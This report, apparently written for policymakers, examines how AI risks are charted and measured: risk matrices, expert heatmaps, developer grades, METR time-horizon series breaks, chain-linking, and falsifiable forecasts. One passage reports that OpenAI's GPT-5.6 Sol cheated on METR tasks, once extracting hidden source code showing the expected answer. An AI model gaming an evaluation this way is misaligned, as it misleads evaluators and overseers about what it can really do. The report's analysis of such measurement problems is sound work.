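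In the 2025 edition, the cells grow towards the top right to show that each step along an axis multiplies the value. The evidence for this change is weak. There is strong evidence for dropping the 1 to 5 numbering, but the government has kept it on both axes. Printing percentages beside the numbers, as the register does, may not be enough, because participants in the second experiment who saw both still got fewer than half of the comparisons right.

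The columns also show likelihood over two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, but over five years for accidents and natural hazards. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years has about a 10% chance over five years if the risk stays constant. On a five-year scale, it would be one column to the right of a flood with a 4% chance over five years, but the matrix puts both in the same column.

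Each risk in the 2025 edition has its own page, where lines extending from a dot show the uncertainty. The main matrix has no room for these lines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the estimates for a mass digital outage, a new risk in 2026, run from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, which covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells. A single position can also be very wrong. The failure of drinking water supplies was in the lowest row for impact in 2025, and the government moved it to the highest in 2026 after further analysis.

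AI itself isn't on the matrix. The government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage, and covers it with 25 others in a separate *Chronic risks analysis*. When an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios where people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that those scenarios were in another register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Leaving AI off the matrix is defensible because a gradual change in the job market has no single date or death toll to plot, but a sudden loss of control could be an emergency like any other in the register.

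According to the 2026 guide, AI makes cyberattacks faster and more efficient and lets less capable people launch them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the matrix's new entries for attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which puts them in the same cell. If AI doubled the likelihood of one of these attacks from 6% to 12%, that attack would stay in the same cell. An AI disaster that killed everyone in the country would be in the same impact row as an accident that killed 1,001 people.

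A ranked list would keep these differences. The invented example below ranks three malicious risks, and each range covers the estimates of an expert panel.

| Risk | Chance over two years | Damage | Expected loss | Range for expected loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on payment systems | 4% | £900 million | £36 million | £5–150 million | Weak |
| AI-run fraud against pensioners | 24% | £110 million | £26 million | £20–35 million | Strong |
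| AI-assisted attack on hospitals | 6% | £150 million | £9 million | £2–30 million | Weak |

If the impact score depended only on cost, fraud and the hospital attack would share a cell on the register's matrix, although one has nearly three times the expected loss of the other. The payments attack would be one column to the left and would look less important than either. The list ranks the payments attack first, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. A minister could fund protection against fraud with some confidence and ask for more work on the payments attack.

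### Heatmaps of expert opinion

*Severity & Concern*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, charts experts' ratings of 24 AI risks in several ways. The ratings come from a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. A scatterplot places each risk by its expected severity and its likelihood of significant harm, much like a risk matrix without cells. A heatmap has a row for each risk and a column for each of five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and colours each cell by the percentage of responses at that level.

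The heatmap shows how far the experts disagree, which most risk matrices don't. The scatterplot doesn't show this disagreement because it reduces each risk to one point. In the invented example below, risks A and B would have the same expected severity.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (negligible) | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
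| 5 (catastrophic) | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Middle half of responses | 3 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 |

Risk C is the most serious by average, but Risk B comes first by share of "catastrophic" responses, which is the default order on one of MIT's other charts. Both orders are valid, so an official who quotes "the top AI risk according to experts" should say which order they used.

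Readers used to risk matrices could also misread the colours. On a risk matrix, a strong colour usually means danger, but on this heatmap it means that many responses fall at the same level. In the example, risk A would have the strongest colour because 80% of responses rate it as moderate. The 20% for risk B is a share of the panel's responses, but readers could easily mistake it for a 20% chance of catastrophe.

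The heatmap's shading doesn't show how strong the evidence behind the ratings is. MIT's severity chart can also show how practical safeguards would change the ratings, in green if they help and red if they don't. Readers also need the size of the change, since even a tiny improvement is green. A ranked list could give each risk's average rating, the middle half of the responses, the change with safeguards and a sentence on the evidence. It would be less eye-catching than a heatmap but much easier to use in a briefing.

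### Letter grades for developers

Some charts rank companies instead of risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives developers letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, independent reviewers graded seven companies in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got higher than a D for its plans to manage extreme risks from future AI.

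A minister can conclude that the reviewers thought Anthropic was doing better than its competitors and that none was doing well. The grades don't show which company is most likely to cause harm, because a careful company with a very powerful model could pose a greater risk than a careless one with a weak model. In an overall grade, good marks in some areas can also make up for bad marks in others, so a reader who saw only the C+ wouldn't know that one area got a D.

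A single letter grade also hides disagreement among reviewers. If an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1, grades of B, B and D average 2.3, or about a C+, the same as three grades of C+. But the reviewer who gave the D may have noticed a serious problem that the others missed. Reviewers also depend largely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a low grade can mean that a company does poor safety work or just that it discloses little about it.

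A list could fix most of this by giving each company's average score, the lowest and highest reviewer scores, and the number of questions on which reviewers had no information. Two companies whose ranges overlap heavily should probably share a rank. A letter grade may still be more effective at embarrassing a company into improving, which is a legitimate aim for a campaign group, but it is a poor basis for a regulator's decision.

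### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Many people who work with risk matrices know their flaws and use them anyway. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices keep workshops on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading results. In a reply to critics, he compares studying a matrix in isolation to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug in real life.

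This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix in a workshop, where placing risks on it can expose disagreements just as comparing percentages does. A matrix is also useful for sorting a long list into risks that need proper analysis and risks that can wait, as long as someone checks rare but catastrophic risks separately. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

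But the defence doesn't apply to the finished chart in a report, because a minister who wasn't at the workshop can't tell whether a cell represents easy agreement or a compromise after an hour's argument. Officials could use the matrix only in the meeting and have everyone place the risks privately before the discussion starts. They could then send the minister a ranked list with the range of those first answers and the main reason they differed.

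## Keeping figures comparable from one edition to the next

A minister who gets a ranked list of risks this year will want to know next year which have moved, so each edition has to give the same quantity, measured the same way and shown in the same place. Suppose one edition puts the chance of a serious attack on hospitals at 3% a year and the next gives a five-year figure of 14%. The annual risk hasn't changed, but a hurried reader will think it has more than quadrupled.

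In statistics, a series break is a change that makes earlier and later figures impossible to compare. AI figures have many of them. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5 has three different published time horizons. The questions and answers on METR's web page give about 2 hours 17 minutes, its January 2026 table gives 3 hours 34 minutes, and Lee, writing in April, gives 3 hours.

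### New tasks and new test software

METR expanded the test set for its January figures from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, dropping 15 and revising another 53. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, an apparent gain of 11% with no change in the model. The estimates for some other models changed much more.

| Model | Old test set (minutes) | New test set (minutes) | Change |
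|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for the oldest models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the old rate gives a 21-fold increase and the new rate a 48-fold one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different thing, but considers the new set better overall.

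In the January release, METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To check the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. On these figures, the new software lowered the result by 7% and the new tasks then raised it by 19%. Some of both changes could be chance, because an AI agent's results vary from run to run. METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the differences between its old and new figures.

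Test software can matter far more than that. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of the task. The foundation uses the lower figure for comparisons with other models. Someone who wants to know the most that Astra can do might reasonably prefer the higher figure, but a report that switched from the lower to the higher between editions would show a 37-point gain that came only from the change in software.

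### Corrections and scoring rules

The January figures were themselves out of date within five weeks. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve that links a task's length to a model's chance of success. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the time horizon came out too high. For a weak model, the mistake tended to make the time horizon too low, so progress also looked slightly faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 is probably a little too high.

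The same post tries out other reasonable ways of doing the calculation. The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
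| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes oddly lowers its time horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and without them it is steeper and reaches 50% sooner. The fall in the fourth row comes mostly from a handful of public tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

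All five values fall inside METR's very wide interval for the model, so none contradicts the published estimate. But the lowest is less than half the highest. If time horizons double every four months, switching between these methods could add or remove nearly five months of apparent progress.

Even in a series with no break, equal steps may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated METR's results for 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range.

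The rule for scoring an attempt can matter more than the curve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
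| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Only the first uses the same scoring rule as the rest of the series, which counts cheating attempts as failures. That rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how it words the instructions. On the first figure, Sol was slightly less capable than Opus 4.6, which came out in February, and an official could easily conclude from that figure alone that progress had stopped. A report that includes such a figure should therefore give the scoring rule and the share of attempts it affected.

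Survey figures also stop being comparable when the organisers change a question. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and later widened the question to cover any business function. A firm that used AI only for its accounts could now answer yes instead of no, so the reported share jumped from roughly a tenth to nearly a fifth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. Only the later rise is good evidence that more firms were adopting AI.

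### How statisticians join a broken series

Statistics offices have dealt with this problem for a long time. An office that tracks consumer prices has to change its basket of goods as people stop buying DVDs and start paying for streaming. If it compared the cost of last year's basket with the cost of this year's, it would mix up changes in prices with changes in what people buy. So it prices both baskets for the same month, called the overlap, and uses the ratio between them to put the old figures on the new basis. This is chain-linking:

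linked value = old value × (overlap value on the new basis ÷ overlap value on the old basis)

With AI tests, the overlap consists of models that have taken both versions. METR's January table has no new figure for Claude Opus 4.1, which had a time horizon of 114 minutes on the old tasks. But it does have both figures for three models of fairly similar ability. Dividing new by old gives 1.17 for Claude Opus 4, 1.29 for o3 and 1.55 for GPT-5. Their geometric mean is 1.33, so the linked value for Opus 4.1 is:

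114 × 1.33 = about 151 minutes

This estimate is rough, since the ratio for Opus 4 alone would give 134 minutes and the ratio for GPT-5 alone would give 177. The choice of models matters even more. Using all seven in the table gives a ratio of 0.96 and a linked value of 110 minutes, because the two versions of GPT-4 lower the average. A single ratio works well if the old and new measures differ by about the same proportion everywhere, and here they don't. In such cases, an author should link each old model through others of similar ability and publish the range.

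METR joined its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series without chain-linking or otherwise adjusting them, and said so. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions, but that match depends partly on this choice. If the figures for those three models had fallen by about half, as those for the two versions of GPT-4 did on average, the long-run trend would be slightly faster. Nobody knows whether they would have fallen, because METR would have to make significant changes to its software to retest the models.

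A developer may permanently withdraw an old model, making it impossible to retest. Partly for this reason, METR retested only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. It ran the new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew them. Anyone planning a new test should run it on models that are about to be withdrawn, even if the test isn't quite finished.

### Back series, labels and a fixed table

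An even better option is to recalculate every earlier figure on the new basis and publish the results as a new back series. How much work this takes depends on the break. After correcting a formula, an organisation can rerun the calculation on results it already has, as METR did in March. It can also apply a new rule on cheating to old results if it kept a record of what each model did, but a new test set requires running every old model again.

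Readers also need to know which version they are looking at. METR labels its two series Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, publishes its data and code, and keeps a dated list of updates on its web page. This is better than what most AI reports do, but it has gaps. In the entry for 3 March, METR wrote only that it had corrected a mistake that affected its measurements. A post explaining how large the effect was did not appear until 20 March. In August the page still showed the old GPT-5 figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, seven months after METR had replaced it. A more useful entry would give the date, the model, the old and new values, and the reason for the change: "29 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, revised from 289 to 320 minutes, new tasks and new test software".

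A minister would probably benefit most from a short core table on the same page of every edition, with the same rows in the same order. In the invented example below, the publisher has changed two of the three measures since the previous edition.

| Measure | 2026 figure as published | 2026 figure on the 2027 basis | 2027 figure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious attack on hospitals | 3% | 3% | 3.5% | Nothing |
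| AI agent's success at breaking into a copy of a hospital network | 30% | 20% | 30% | Harder network |
| Hospitals with tested backup systems | 45% | Not available | 60% | New survey question |

On the harder network, the AI agent's success rate has risen by half from last year's 20%, although the two published figures alone would suggest no improvement. For the backup systems, the table shows that nobody knows how much of the increase is real. If the publisher stops measuring something, its row should stay for at least one more edition with a note explaining why measurement stopped. Otherwise, an awkward trend can disappear from the report unnoticed.

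### What recurring AI reports do

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a kind of chain-linking in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them. When models get full marks on one benchmark, harder ones can continue the series. Old scores can change slightly whenever Epoch recalculates. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a small change when the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A bigger drawback for decision-makers is that the score isn't a number of hours or a probability, so the index is much more suitable for following the pace of progress than for deciding whether to buy a safeguard.

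The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses more familiar units. It estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that AI models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. METR's more recent figure for software tasks in general is about four months. The two figures cover different tasks and dates, and either difference would be enough to explain the gap, so comparing them doesn't show that hacking ability is growing half as fast as general software ability.

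Developers have started to publish internal trends. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It is good practice to give the figures for both dates in the same document and for the same ranges of task length, as this update does.

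However, these are real tasks that researchers chose to give to the agents, not a fixed test. OpenAI also reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing code to run finished models. An agent given equal numbers of these two kinds of task would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers noticed that it was better at monitoring and made that 70% of its tasks, its success rate would rise to 63% even though the agent had not improved. Statistics offices avoid this by holding the mix fixed, and OpenAI could do the same by reporting what October's rate would have been with March's mix of tasks.

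OpenAI measures how much its researchers use AI in dollars, so a price change can look like a change in use. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62% from September, at the list prices that outside customers pay. In November, OpenAI launched a new version of Astra at prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who switches to it and uses it just as much will appear to use 20% less in the next edition. Economists solve this problem by valuing every year's output at the same prices, which OpenAI could easily do too. It could also count the amount of text its models process instead.

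Figures from successive documents can look like a trend when they aren't one. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives three recent estimates of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic: 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 in a later estimate. The first is a minimum, not a best guess, and the last is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's range for how much faster capabilities are advancing than before runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, wide enough to contain all three estimates. These three numbers are therefore poor evidence that the speed-up is growing, though it may well be.

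### Comparing one developer with another

A regulator comparing companies has all these problems at once, because each company chooses its own tests, software and scoring rules. Even a shared test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports two differences in how the two models were tested.

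- **Tasks counted:** Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The organisers left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in for Fable.
- **Effort:** OpenAI ran Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting.

The missing tasks probably don't explain Astra's lead. They make up about 7% of the test, so a model's average on those nine tasks would have to differ from its average on the rest by roughly 70 points to close the 5.5-point gap. Comparing the two models on the 113 tasks they have in common would show whether the lead holds. The difference in effort matters more for the claim about cost, since a model at its maximum setting usually costs more to run and may gain little from the extra effort. A fairer chart would show each model's score at several levels of spending.

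Often there are no figures to compare. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data on its internal use of AI as detailed as OpenAI's, so his comparison of real work with benchmarks leaves Anthropic out almost entirely. A regulator could mistake the missing data for a sign of good or bad performance. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Such a rule would help more if it also set fixed definitions.

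STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about their evaluations, is a step towards describing tests consistently. METR staff contributed to it, and METR (2025) describes it as focused for now on chemical and biological weapons. If two companies follow such a standard, their results may still not be comparable, but readers can at least find out why.

Capability thresholds are harder to compare than test scores, because a company can redefine a level and keep reporting that no model has reached it. In 2025 Anthropic's policy had a level called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. The nearest equivalent now is CB-2, which is about novel weapons. A model could be below both levels, but "not reached" means something slightly different for each. When a developer changes a definition, it should say whether its latest model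 would have reached the level under the old one.

A threshold can also seem to move when someone else applies it. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, based on METR's investigation of Anthropic, that the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Readers following the trend need to know who made each judgement.

### When a measure has to go

The strongest objection to keeping measures fixed is that AI models become too capable for them. A table of tests that every model passes would be comparable across editions but useless. METR released a larger test set at the end of January 2026, and its progress report for February already described the set as nearly saturated.

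A test near its limit can distort the trend even if the test itself hasn't changed. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the test had stopped measuring it properly.

Both keeping and changing a benchmark's tasks can make a forecast hard to check, as Cotra's forecast of AI time horizons shows. In January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Nearly all of her range was above 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Keeping the old tasks would have kept the figures comparable but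 left her forecast impossible to check. The far longer tasks that METR added in November extend the measurable range, but a 24-hour time horizon on the new tasks may not be the same thing she was forecasting in January.

Publishers have to replace tests that no longer separate good models from better ones. They should have the new test ready while the best models still fail a fair share of the old one, and then report results on both for at least one edition. If every model already gets nearly full marks on the old test, readers learn very little from seeing the two sets of results together. Running both tests costs more, and a small organisation may struggle to pay for it when it can barely keep up with new models.

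Some of the newer tests will be harder to keep comparable from year to year than METR's original tasks, because people have to judge the results. Newsroom America reports that METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests for AI systems, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings show a trend only if reviewers applied the same bar both times, and reviewers may become stricter or more generous as they get used to better work. METR could check this by mixing some of last year's designs with this year's, hiding which is which, and seeing whether the old ones still get the same ratings.

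## Writing risk claims that can turn out wrong

Readers who have comparable editions of a report can see what has changed and check whether earlier forecasts came true. They can check a forecast only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "Criminals using AI will close at least five of the country's hospitals for a day or more in 2027" is falsifiable, because in January 2028 anyone can count the previous year's closures. No observation would show that "AI could pose serious risks to hospitals" was wrong.

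### What one outcome can show

If a panel gives the hospital attack a 10% chance, neither an attack nor a year without one proves the forecast wrong. A single outcome can do that only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

One outcome is still evidence. Suppose a second panel put the chance at 60%. If the attack happens, the result favours the second panel by 6 to 1, because it gave the attack six times the probability that the first panel did. If there is no attack, the result favours the first panel by 2.25 to 1, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second panel gave it 40%. A minister who had trusted both panels equally should then trust one more than the other, but shouldn't dismiss either over a single year.

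### The parts of a testable claim

Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 it is "plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. These three possibilities describe the uncertainty fairly, but like the OECD's four scenarios, they cover nearly everything that could happen, so nobody will be able to prove the claim wrong.

A testable claim has five parts: an event, a measure, a date, a probability and resolution criteria (written rules for deciding whether the event has happened). The table shows the sentence rewritten using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, whose best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. The probabilities are invented.

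| Part | Original sentence | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Progress slows, continues or accelerates | The best score rises by under 30 points, by 30 to 54, or by more than 54 |
| Measure | None | Epoch's Capabilities Index |
| Date | Between now and 2030 | From 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2029 |
| Probability | "Plausible" | 25%, 45% and 30% |
| Resolution criteria | None | Epoch's scores for both dates, taken from the edition online on 31 January 2030. If Epoch has dropped the index, three named outsiders choose a substitute |

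At the recent pace, the score would rise by 42 points in three years, the middle of the range for steady progress. Both scores have to come from the same edition because Epoch sometimes revises old scores, which would create a small break in the series. The new version is narrower than the original because an index of test scores doesn't capture everything people mean by progress. Bengio's team might also have struggled to agree on probabilities. If so, it could have published the range of its members' answers.

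Sceptics write vague forecasts too. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) publicly registers some predictions so that they will count, including that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. This prediction has a date but no measure of self-improvement, so people on both sides will probably claim to have been right.

### Deciding whether the event happened

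Resolution criteria that look clear can still fail. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, people bet play money on the longest time horizon that METR measures for any AI system by the end of the year. At one point traders put the chance of a figure above 16 hours at 71%. But METR gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating, so traders on either side of 16 hours could find a figure to support them.

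A company can also stop using the measure that a forecast depends on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk rating for persuasion during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April, so the question had no answer. The organisers could have guarded against this by naming a fallback measure that OpenAI didn't control.

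When no measure exists, forecasters can settle a question by asking people. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median answer was 80% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

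That 80% is a forecast of what the panel will think, but readers can easily mistake it for the chance of AGI itself. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that launched the panel, thank the institute for correcting an error it had made about an earlier question of this kind.

### Scoring many forecasts

Readers can judge a forecaster much better from many forecasts than from one. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a panel gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about ten should happen. Small samples can mislead. If four out of ten such events happened, the panel would look poorly calibrated, but a perfectly calibrated panel would see at least four about 12% of the time.

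A panel can be well calibrated but not very useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, helps show the difference. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. In this invented example, two panels forecast the same 100 events, 20 of which happen.

| | Forecasts | Events that happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 20% for all 100 | 20 | 0.16 |
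| Panel B | 80% for 20 of them | 16 | 0.07 |
| | 5% for the other 80 | 4 | |

Both panels are perfectly calibrated, but only panel B's forecasts would help a ministry decide which events to prepare for.

Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer similar questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5 on the institute's own test. The NATO officials in Friedman's surveys scored 0.27 to 0.29, but they answered different questions, so these figures don't show that superforecasters are three times as good as the officials.

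### The limit for rare harms

Scoring works badly for the harms that worry people most. Suppose one panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 10%, and a year passes without one. The first panel gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so this evidence favours the first panel by only 1.1 to 1. If the risk stayed constant, it would take 32 years without a catastrophe to favour the first panel by 20 to 1. Distinguishing an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1% to the same standard would take more than 300 years.

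Combining many forecasts helps only a little. Suppose a team makes 100 independent forecasts of different rare harms, each at 1%, and none of the harms occurs. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of this record would be 0.97^100, or 4.8%, which barely meets the usual 5% standard for doubting that rate. If the true rate were 2%, the chance would be 13%, so the team can't rule out having understated the risk by half.

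Forecasts about AI are also unlikely to be independent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts see the recent underestimates of AI progress as one big correlated error, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. On that view, a forecaster who got 20 AI questions wrong may have made a single mistake, which was to underestimate overall progress.

The Brier score also gives forecasters very little reason to take a rare harm seriously. If the true chance is 1%, someone who says 1% will average 0.0099 and someone who says 0% will average 0.0100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes the rule's success partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which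 didn't happen. A forecaster who dismissed every possible disaster could therefore have an excellent record until one happened.

The problem is worse for extinction forecasts, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true. A forecaster's good record on other questions therefore can't settle the dispute over whether extinction probabilities should guide policy.

### Testing what comes before the harm

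Authors can partly overcome this limit by making testable claims about things connected to the harm, such as leading indicators. A leading indicator is something measurable that should change before the harm occurs, such as an AI agent's success at breaking into a copy of a hospital network.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a study in which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Nobody can check that estimate yet. Most of the experts also predicted that AI wouldn't cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. An error of about five years in the prediction that can be checked is a good reason to put a wider range around their estimate of the epidemic risk.

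People can agree on the reading of a leading indicator but disagree about what it means. Because of this problem, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Some people expect AI that can automate AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that it would have such dramatic effects. An author who uses an indicator should therefore also state how much a given change in it would change the risk estimate.

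Conditional forecasts give a probability that applies only if something else happens first. A panel might put the chance of a hospital attack at 6% if a developer releases a certain hacking model openly and 3% if not. Readers can score only the forecast whose condition comes true.

A conditional forecast also doesn't necessarily describe cause and effect. Suppose forecasters expect more attacks in countries that buy backup systems than in countries that don't. They may think that governments buy backups when they are already in danger. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which isn't possible with a real country.

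Shorter-range questions can be checked sooner. For example, *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) includes a question from the forecasting site Metaculus on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which it was. But forecasters who are accurate over a few months may not be accurate over a decade. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters were only as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days.

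A long-range forecast can include intermediate predictions that readers can check sooner. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, using its own more precise definition. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all but says it would have been better to make intermediate ones too. If Anthropic had stated what it expected its models to be able to do by mid-2026, readers could have started checking then.

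Authors can also state in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a panel puts the yearly risk of a hospital attack at 3%, and an AI agent will try to break into the copied network again in December. The panel can state before the test which results would change its estimate.

| Agent's success rate in December | Chance of this result | New risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 20% | 5% |
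| 20% to 50% | 40% | 3% |
| Below 20% | 40% | 2% |

The new estimates, weighted by how likely the panel thinks each result is, have to average out to today's estimate:

0.2 × 5% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.4 × 2% = 3%

If they averaged 4%, the panel would already expect to raise its estimate and should do so now. The table also makes it harder for the panel to explain away an unwelcome result, and it shows a minister in November how the December test might change the estimate.

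### How AI forecasts have turned out

The survey that included OpenAI's risk ratings is a useful example because its organisers fixed the questions before 2025's results were known. The 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most of those who reported experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to be able to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. The table shows some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

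| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

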